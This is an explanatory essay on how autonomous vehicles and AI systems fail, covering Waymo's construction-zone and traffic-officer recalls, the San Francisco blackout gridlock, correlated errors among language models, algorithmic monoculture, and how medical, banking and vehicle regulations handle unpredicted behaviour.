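In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

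Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. To illustrate how these causes can combine, suppose that the planner gives a penalty of 4 to staying near a hazard and 10 to entering a construction zone. If the software is set to treat the lane closure as certain, the car stays where it is. But if it estimates the chance of a closure at only 30%, the expected penalty for crossing the cones is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than 4, so the car drives through.

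One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his Waymo sped up in a construction zone in May and that police chased it. Waymo suspended freeway trips and recalled 3,871 cars. It improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another car came up behind police who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

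On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard" to the public. The department said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars, but it had no permanent remedy by the end of November. It reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents, but construction workers are exposed in a way other road users are not.

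Phil Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, had already questioned how well Waymo checks its rapid updates and whether the trouble was a side effect of moving to a single learned network. The incidents in the autumn strengthen his first point, but Waymo's filings do not describe its software in enough detail to answer the second. Construction zones are difficult partly because they vary so much. Better information about planned closures would have helped in Phoenix, but it would not help a car recognise cones that workers had just put out.

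### The officer behind the traffic

Police and other officials sometimes direct traffic by hand. In a blog post from May 2024, Waymo gave obeying a crossing guard as an example of a common situation that its cars could handle. Two years later, on 8 May 2026, one of its cars obeyed an officer's signal and still crashed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the sequence from the recall filing:

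1. An officer at an intersection signalled to the car to stop, and it did.
2. Passing traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer.
3. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward.
4. Another vehicle came out from behind a large obstruction, and the two collided.

*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view.

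Waymo has not published the rule that its software followed, but a simple one could produce this behaviour. For example, the car might wait whenever it can see a stop signal and otherwise go when the road is clear. That works as long as the officer stays in view. The table compares this rule with one that keeps the last signal in memory until the officer gives a new one.

| Situation | Rule based on visible signals | Rule with memory |
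|---|---|---|
| Officer signals "stop" | Wait | Wait |
| Traffic hides the officer, and the road looks clear | Go | Wait |
| Officer reappears and signals "go" | Go | Go |
| Officer has left without signalling again | Go | Wait indefinitely |

A driverless car can ignore an officer standing behind a lorry, even though nobody would write a rule telling it to. It does this because it assumes that no signal is in force when it cannot see one, whereas a human driver knows that the officer is still there.

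Memory also creates a new problem, shown in the last row. A car that waits for an officer who has gone home will block the intersection, so the software needs a way to decide when an instruction has expired. It could look for other evidence, such as traffic lights working normally again, or ask a remote assistant. Either can go wrong too, as the school bus in Austin showed.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the collision. The gap in the car's view was foreseeable, because large vehicles often hide people at busy intersections. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is partly social, and that people signal to each other in ways no traffic code covers. He asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use.

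### Tesla's driver-assistance systems

Most Teslas need a driver who watches the road and can take over, so responsibility for an accident is harder to divide. In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot, the system involved in the Florida crash of 2016. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers. Crashes continued after the recall, and NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether it was adequate.

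In October 2024, NHTSA also opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and changes lanes under a driver's supervision. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. NHTSA opened another a year later after reports that cars had run red lights or driven against traffic. More recently, it began investigating the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, one day after the taxi launched in Austin (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026)). An investigation does not establish a defect, but poor visibility and red lights are among the most predictable hazards in driving.

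### How many of these were surprises?

Two older Waymo recalls followed crashes. The company's first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, which it called a "rare scenario" (The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024)). The truck was being towed at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go. The other recall followed at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024 (NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*).

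The nine cases whose causes are reasonably clear can be sorted by what mainly went wrong:

| Case | Main problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Missing requirement | The design made no allowance for pedestrians away from a crosswalk |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Missing requirement | The car detected the water but did not stop |
| Waymo, police holding back traffic | Missing requirement (probably) | The car treated the police as traffic to overtake |
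| Cruise, 2023 | Perception error | The software mistook the crash for a side impact |
| Waymo, chains and gates | Perception error | The software missed thin barriers |
| Waymo, construction zones and closed lanes | Perception error, partly wrong priorities | The software failed to recognise closures or put other hazards first |
| Waymo, officer directing traffic | Lost memory of an instruction | The signal stopped counting when the officer was out of view |
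| Waymo, towed truck | True surprise | The truck's angle misled the prediction software |
| Waymo, school buses in 2025 | True surprise | A new prediction method triggered an older feature |

Only two of the nine look like true surprises, and both are debatable. Tow trucks are common, although that angle was unusual. The cause of the school bus failure was surprising, but driving past a stopped bus was an obvious failure to test for, and Waymo could have tested for it after every software change without knowing what might cause it.

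The groups also overlap. Uber's software lost track of how Herzberg had been moving whenever it reclassified her, much as Waymo's car lost the officer's instruction. The grouping also relies heavily on short explanations from the companies, which have an interest in how they describe a defect.

Floods, cones and police officers have troubled Waymo's cars. These are familiar to people, but The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the situations that trouble the cars as new and unexpected. Waymo's engineers could reply that their task is harder than it looks in hindsight, because even familiar hazards can combine in more ways than anyone can list.

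### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Crash rates are also part of the evidence, because a car can make strange mistakes and still crash less often than people do. Rivers notes that Waymo now claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In November 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Its safety chief's claim of "12 times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes is the same as the 92% figure, since one twelfth is about 8%.

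A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, found that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). Peer review gives some protection against bad methods, and companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the count. The human crash rate is harder to establish because researchers have to allow for unreported crashes and for differences in where and when the cars drive. The distance is also much too short to settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take at least 275 million miles.

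The Los Angeles Times independently analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but that the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. For example, if a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate falls by a quarter, it has three times as many crashes. The falling rate does not show how the cars compare with human drivers.

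The evidence overall favours Waymo's claim that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, though the exact percentages should be treated with caution. This does not show that the cars are safer in every situation. The incidents in closed lanes and most of those with school buses do not count towards the crash rate because nobody was hit. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets but worse around roadworks, the average will not show the difference until a car hits a worker.

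### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, the car braked as soon as it detected the child and slowed from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026)). A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so braking removed at least 1 − (6/17)² = 88% of it. Waymo says an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child considerably harder.

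The other reading is that the car should have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Children were likely to be about, and the parked SUV blocked the view. If a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, then

(speed at impact)² = (speed before braking)² − 2ad

By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 miles per hour to 6 or less before the collision. Braking therefore reduced the square of its speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car travelling at 15 miles per hour would have stopped in time if it had braked equally hard from the same point. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that driving two miles per hour slower could have prevented the collision.

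The car may well do better than the person Waymo compares it with, who approaches at the same speed and reacts more slowly. But a careful parent who knows the school might have approached more slowly, though plenty of other drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, and NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school.

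## How can one weakness affect a whole fleet or many firms at once?

When hundreds of cars run the same software and rely on the same staff, one weakness can stop many of them at once, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component, a model or a trigger.

### The San Francisco blackout

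A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. If the software has low confidence that the car can go, it may request confirmation from a remote assistant, and the car waits for the reply.

Waymo introduced confirmation checks for dark traffic signals as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up.

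Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The city gave its side two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
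| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote help rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

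Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), counted these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but The Voice of San Francisco confirmed that some cars stopped more than once. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff, tow trucks or emergency workers had to retrieve about 60 cars, a few of which had parked out of the way.

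Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Stalled cars also held up city buses and trams in at least seven places, including one where the delay lasted 41 minutes.

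The two filings do not fully agree. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had records of at least four. Waymo reported no notable problems in the first hours, but the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so the backlog cannot explain every blockage. At a public hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo still keeps such figures confidential, as Hatlestad (2026) complained in November in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*.

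### How the queue grew

Invented numbers show how quickly a queue like this can grow. Suppose that remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute, and a large fleet normally sends 20. If demand jumps to 90, then after t minutes

backlog = (90 − 30) × t

After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting. Staff handle 30 requests a minute, so the next car will wait 20 minutes. If new requests then fall back to 20 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only ten a minute and takes an hour to clear. A delay like this may partly explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, although Waymo also let cars finish trips already under way.

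Waiting cars can make matters worse by holding up other cars, which then ask for help too. Suppose every ten waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. If B is the number of cars waiting, the backlog grows as

dB/dt = 90 + 0.1B − 30

and reaches about 1,030 after ten minutes. Restoring the traffic lights would no longer be enough. Even if the original demand fell back to 20 a minute, the waiting cars would add 103 requests a minute, and staff could answer only 30. On these numbers, they can catch up only if they act while fewer than 100 cars are waiting.

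In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor queue management may also be a cause. He has seen driverless-car companies manage their queues badly, and he warned that this can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. According to KQED, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. That can be plenty when cars need help at different times, but it is far too few when a blackout leaves hundreds of them needing help in the same hour.

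### Emergent, or badly planned?

Waymo's cars obstructed ambulances although nobody had programmed them to. Each car followed a cautious rule, and the gridlock was emergent behaviour that arose from the interaction of many cars following it at the same time. A test of one car would have missed the problem, because a single car gets its answer promptly and drives on.

But Waymo could have foreseen the overload. It knew how many cars and assistants it had, and earthquakes are a known risk in San Francisco. The city also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Philip Koopman called the December stoppage a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). He is right that the remedy lay with management, since Waymo could have hired more assistants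 or changed the rule long before the stoppage.

In March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, China, which police attributed to a system malfunction. If one fault disabled all the cars, this was a common-cause failure but perhaps not emergent behaviour, because a single car with the same fault would also have stopped. But "system malfunction" is a vague explanation, and the fault itself could have come from parts of the software interacting unexpectedly.

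Because of this difference, Baidu's engineers might find a fault like that by examining one car or one server, while Waymo's had to consider how many cars would request help at the same time.

### Robotaxis that wait for each other

Smith was struck by images of Waymo's cars blocking one another during the blackout. In the extreme case, which engineers call a deadlock, car A waits for B to move, B waits for C, and C waits for A. Although each car is behaving carefully, none will move unless somebody intervenes.

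The order in which staff answer requests then matters. Suppose six cars are in a line and the front car was the last to ask for help. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they will tell five cars to go before any of them has room to move. Smith points out that a company may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent.

A quarter of the 42 incidents that the city recorded that day involved more than one driverless car. The magazine Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to a summary of the investigation by the Ukrainian website GSMinfo, six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, and San Francisco's bus drivers reported more than 100 problems. Calls from the city's transport controllers to Waymo to resolve such problems took about 20 minutes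 on average, according to Futurism.

Heavy traffic, like a power cut, can strand many cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge for so long that some ran out of battery and needed towing. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* puts it higher. Remote assistance is the usual way to clear such a jam, but a car with a flat battery cannot follow an assistant's advice.

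### When a safe stop is not safe

A driverless car that cannot continue makes a safe stop, and engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Stopping is often sensible because a stationary car will not hit anyone, but it can still cause harm by blocking the way.

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin in which three people died. The ambulance had to take another route, and a police officer moved the car into a garage. Firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars in the emergency corridor over the next few minutes, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

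Smith wants the engineering standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under that standard, a "level 4" car must be able to reach that condition without human help, while a "level 3" car may depend on a person to take over. He says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. Setting a minimum would give companies a reason to make their cars clear the road by themselves.

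A rule that cars must always pull over would cause other accidents. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman as it moved out of traffic after a collision. Whether a car should stop at once or move first depends on what is under and around it, and on who else needs the road. Its sensors can detect some of this, but it may have no information about an ambulance ten streets away.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

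Hospitals and banks often try to limit mistakes by having one system check another. As with a car's camera and radar, this helps much less if the two tend to fail together. Suppose that each checker misses 5% of errors, and that a fifth of each checker's failures have a shared cause, such as the same misleading training data. Those failures always happen together, and the rest remain independent. With n checkers, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

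(0.2 × 0.05) + (0.8 × 0.05)ⁿ

| Number of checkers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

With two checkers, the shared cause makes a joint failure almost five times as likely. A third checker hardly helps, because no number of checkers with the same blind spot can bring the joint failure rate below 1%. A bank would do better to spend the money for a third checker on finding out what the first two have in common.

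Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but large and accurate models made similar errors even when from different companies. The results of Ross and colleagues' trading experiment were consistent with this, though it included only seven models.

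Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will give the same correct answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error. That could inflate the correlation, especially for the most accurate models. But errors in the answer key seem unlikely to account for a rate as high as 60%, so a hospital should not assume that a second company's model is an independent check. The hospital can test both models on cases with known answers and count how often they fail together.

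### Hospitals and lenders that share a model

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many organisations on the same model or very similar ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed firms that choose in turn from the same group of job applicants. They proved that if all the firms use the same algorithm, they can end up with worse employees overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement and never suddenly fails. When firms judge applicants separately, a later firm can hire someone whom the first underrated, whereas firms that share a ranking all rely on the same mistakes.

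Lending has a similar problem. Suppose that a model shared by two lenders misjudges 8% of applicants, while loan officers at the two lenders each misjudge 10%, independently of each other. Each applicant applies to both lenders.

| Outcome | Shared model | Separate loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay, refused by both | 8% | 1% |
| Applicants who would default, approved by at least one | 8% | 19% |

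The shared model is better for each lender and prevents more bad loans, but it shuts out eight times as many reliable borrowers. Whether monoculture is harmful on balance depends on whether making bad loans is worse than shutting out reliable borrowers. At present, this trade-off concerns established credit models more than language models.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial models for text, images and speech on 11 datasets and found that some people got a wrong result from every available model. Improvements to individual models rarely helped these people and mostly benefited those whom another model already classified correctly. On images of skin disease, the study also found racial disparities in the models' predictions but not in human ones. A patient who goes to another hospital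 for a second opinion may therefore get the same wrong result.

Hospitals can also develop a queue like the one in San Francisco. Suppose a model usually refers 40 uncertain scans a day to a radiologist who can read 60. If a scanner update makes the model unsure about 180 scans a day, the backlog grows by 120 a day. Other hospitals that installed the same update would be short of radiologists in the same week, so they could not lend any.

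### Could such a failure become catastrophic?

San Francisco's officials worry more about a larger fleet in a larger emergency than about the December blackout. An earthquake can cause gas leaks that start fires, and it can destroy some roads that rescuers need. Hatlestad reports that Lurie has warned that stalled cars could block emergency crews. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Roy, 2025) describes similar concerns about floods. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to GSMinfo.

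A small increase in the share of junctions blocked by stalled cars can make a long journey much less likely to be clear. If an ambulance must pass 20 junctions, and stalled cars block each one independently with probability q, the chance of a clear run is (1 − q)^20. This is 98% if q is 0.1%, but only 67% if q is 2%. An ambulance can usually find another route, as the one in Austin did, but after an earthquake that route may be closed too.

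Shared software can spread a failure much further than one city. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but hospitals and airlines had trouble for days because staff had to repair many machines by hand. The cause was an ordinary software fault, not emergent behaviour, but the incident shows how little time there may be to react when many critical services install the same software at once.

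A medical model that misses one kind of patient could do more damage than a failure that stops everything, because it is harder to notice. If 500 hospitals use the model and each misses one serious case a week, 10,000 patients will have gone without treatment after 20 weeks, but each hospital will have seen only 20 of them. Herding by trading programs would do damage faster, but exchanges can halt trading, whereas patients' illnesses would continue while hospitals looked for the fault.

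There are also good reasons to doubt that these failures will become catastrophic. The city's filing describes delays in San Francisco but attributes no death or injury to them. Most of the emergency calls that day were unrelated to driverless cars, and the city admits that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout. Human drivers also jam the roads in a disaster. Most of the stalled cars eventually drove on, and emergency workers could move others manually. For a failure to spread across a whole health system or banking system, many organisations would have to depend on the same component, receive the same trigger, and have no workable fallback. Removing any one of these conditions limits the damage.

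Companies can also act before the triggering event. Waymo tracked a storm in November 2026, reduced its Bay Area fleet in advance and then paused the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* names only two places where Waymo cars were stuck. However, a flood tests the cars differently from a blackout, and companies would not have this kind of warning before an earthquake.

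It is therefore more plausible that a fleet would make an existing disaster worse than that it would cause one by itself. Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for sudden surges in requests for help and a way to mark an area as having no power, so that its cars there make fewer requests. Neither change would help much if the mobile network failed and the cars could not reach anyone. Smith raised that possibility within days of the blackout, and did not know whether Waymo had a backup.

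## Why is it hard to write rules for behaviour that nobody has predicted?

Regulators can make a company repair its product after a failure like the San Francisco blackout. To prevent such a failure, they need rules that work before anybody knows what will go wrong. Lawmakers and engineers have usually written safety rules on five assumptions:

1. The product has a stated purpose.
2. Its maker can list the hazards in advance.
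3. The version in use behaves like the version somebody tested.
4. Somebody can explain its decisions.
5. A particular person is responsible for what it does.

All five hold fairly well for a hip implant or a car with a driver, but emergent behaviour undermines each in a different way.

### A stated purpose

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent mainly from the maker's claims and the product's design, and it reviews the device for the use the maker states. Doctors may use the device for other purposes. Under a rule the FDA revised in 2021, the maker's knowledge of those other uses does not by itself give the device a new intended use.

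This test doesn't work well for general language models. Hekler and Buettner's summariser also diagnoses, but its maker could truthfully claim to have sold a summariser, so the FDA might never review the diagnoses.

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe a similar problem under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. A manufacturer normally works forwards from a stated intended use, estimating its risks, reducing them and monitoring those that remain. In their hypothetical example, a language model helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with suspected lung cancer. One doctor uses it as intended, to look for cancer in an X-ray, but another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers, so the device is now being used for a disease that no risk estimate covers.

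The later steps then go wrong too. Suppose the model sometimes invents symptoms that are not in the patient's notes. The maker cannot easily estimate how often this will happen, because it depends on what doctors type. Rating every invented symptom by its worst outcome makes the whole device look unacceptable, but treating them all as a minor quirk understates the danger. Further training may correct some errors about one disease but also improve the model's answers about diseases the device is not meant for, which encourages doctors to ask about them.

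Onitiu and colleagues want makers to fix a model's intended use only after exploring what it can do and settling which questions doctors should ask and which risks remain for each. This is sensible, but the argument rests on an invented case, and exploration finds only the abilities that somebody thinks to try. They also overstate the problem by suggesting that the model may learn new diseases in use. Unless the maker retrains it, the doctor's question brings out an ability that the model already had on release. The maker could also replace the text box with a single button marked "check for lung cancer". Doctors could then use the model only for its stated purpose, but they would lose most of what makes a language model useful.

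The EU's AI Act of 2024 also depends on a system's purpose. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of several listed uses, such as judging creditworthiness, or if it is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after release. These duties do not apply yet, because amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. Cars are largely exempt, although the European Commission must take the duties into account when it writes vehicle rules.

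Under the Act, a hospital or bank that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on these duties. This rule covers a deliberate change of purpose, but it is much less clear that a doctor who types an unusual question has changed the system's purpose deliberately.

### A list of hazards

Safety engineers begin by identifying the potential hazards, and then assess each one and choose a safeguard for it, as the National Academies describe. A simple estimate of a product's total risk is

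R = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of hazard i and sᵢ is the severity of the harm. A hazard that is missing from the list adds nothing to R, so a maker with a poor imagination can get a reassuring figure for a dangerous product.

Any list of the situations a machine-learning system must handle will always have gaps. The National Academies point out that a system working in the open world will meet new kinds of vehicle or disease, even within its approved conditions. They also note that the training data serve as the system's specification, and nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and lidar reading.

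For cars, the international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, tackles the gaps directly. It covers vehicles that work as designed and are still dangerous, because a sensor or program has limits or because people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. Engineers sort driving situations into four groups:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A red light in clear weather | Low sun that blinds a camera |
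| Unknown | An odd vehicle that the software happens to avoid | A new prediction method that makes cars pass school buses, before anybody notices |

Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous groups. They fix known hazards or keep the car away from them, and they search for unknown ones with analysis, simulation and road tests. They must then argue that the remaining unknown hazards are acceptably rare. Few other safety rules are so explicit that such hazards exist. But engineers can only estimate how many remain, and that estimate is subject to all the limits of testing. A software release or a move to another city can also create more.

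ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds guidance for the machine-learning parts of a car. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish before its members agree on a full standard. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for a model, trace how its data, design or training could make it fall short, support their claim of safety with evidence, and keep checking after release. American federal law does not require companies to follow either document.

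The AI Act requires providers to assess "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, a phrase that seems to leave out emergent behaviour, but they must also assess risks found through monitoring after release.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, has tried a method that doesn't need a complete list of possible behaviours. In November 2026 it issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may rate each use of AI on seven factors, including how serious a wrong decision would be, whether the bank could reverse it, and how much the system does without approval. An agent that can start customer payments may therefore rank as riskier than a more sophisticated model that drafts internal memos.

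This method works better for behaviour nobody has predicted, because a bank can check what an agent is allowed to do without predicting what it will do. It works less well for herding, because each agent's trade may be harmless on its own.

### A version that stays as tested

A maker that significantly changes a medical device normally has to get the FDA to review it again. Since 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company might get permission to retrain a kidney-alarm model every year and release the new version if it catches at least as many cases as the old one. The device's intended use must stay the same.

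A plan agreed in advance for updating a medical AI system gets improvements to patients sooner, but the maker tests for the changes it expects. Like D'Amour and colleagues' kidney models, a retrained version could pass the agreed test but behave differently on the ward. The maker could add stress tests to the plan, but only for weaknesses it already suspects.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan in its original assessment, and that either affects whether the system complies with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A system's behaviour can also change without any modification, because the patients are different or users have found a new way to use it. The provider then has no duty to repeat the assessment, although it must still monitor the system and report serious incidents.

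American banks long relied on 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for validating each model before use, monitoring it and reviewing it at least once a year. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces new guidance that still covers validation and monitoring, but excludes generative AI (which includes language models) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models among the other documents the agencies rescinded.

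Regulators' guidance on model risk covers the statistical model a bank uses to predict whether an applicant will repay, but not the language model that reads the applicant's bank statements. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap. According to Steptoe, it recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary, or if updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications change its behaviour. Suppliers are a particular difficulty because they may replace the model inside a product while the bank's contract stays the same, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out. But the framework guides examiners and creates no new duties for banks.

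An agent's behaviour can also change when the agent gains new tools or receives new prompts, even if the model stays the same. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, warned of this in its final guidance on AI in October 2026 (PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026)).

Carmakers in the United States do not need federal approval to update their software. Waymo could release both the change that led its cars to pass school buses illegally and the fix that failed to end the violations without first showing NHTSA that they were safe. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval and return to the authority if it does. But an engineer who examined only Waymo's new prediction method might still have concluded that the update did not affect the approval.

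### A decision that somebody can explain

An American lender that refuses a loan must be able to give the applicant the specific main reasons, normally within 30 days of a complete application. Under the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, "your score was too low" is not specific enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that the complexity of a lender's algorithm does not excuse it from giving specific reasons.

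To explain a refusal under a simple points system, the lender looks for the items on which the applicant lost the most points. This is harder when facts interact. Suppose a model refuses people only if they have both a short job history and high debts. Each problem looks decisive for a refused applicant, because the model would approve the loan if either were removed. But neither seems to matter if we start from an ideal applicant, who would still be approved with just one of them. A lender could reasonably report both reasons. A neural network may contain thousands of such interactions, and different explanation methods can rank them differently.

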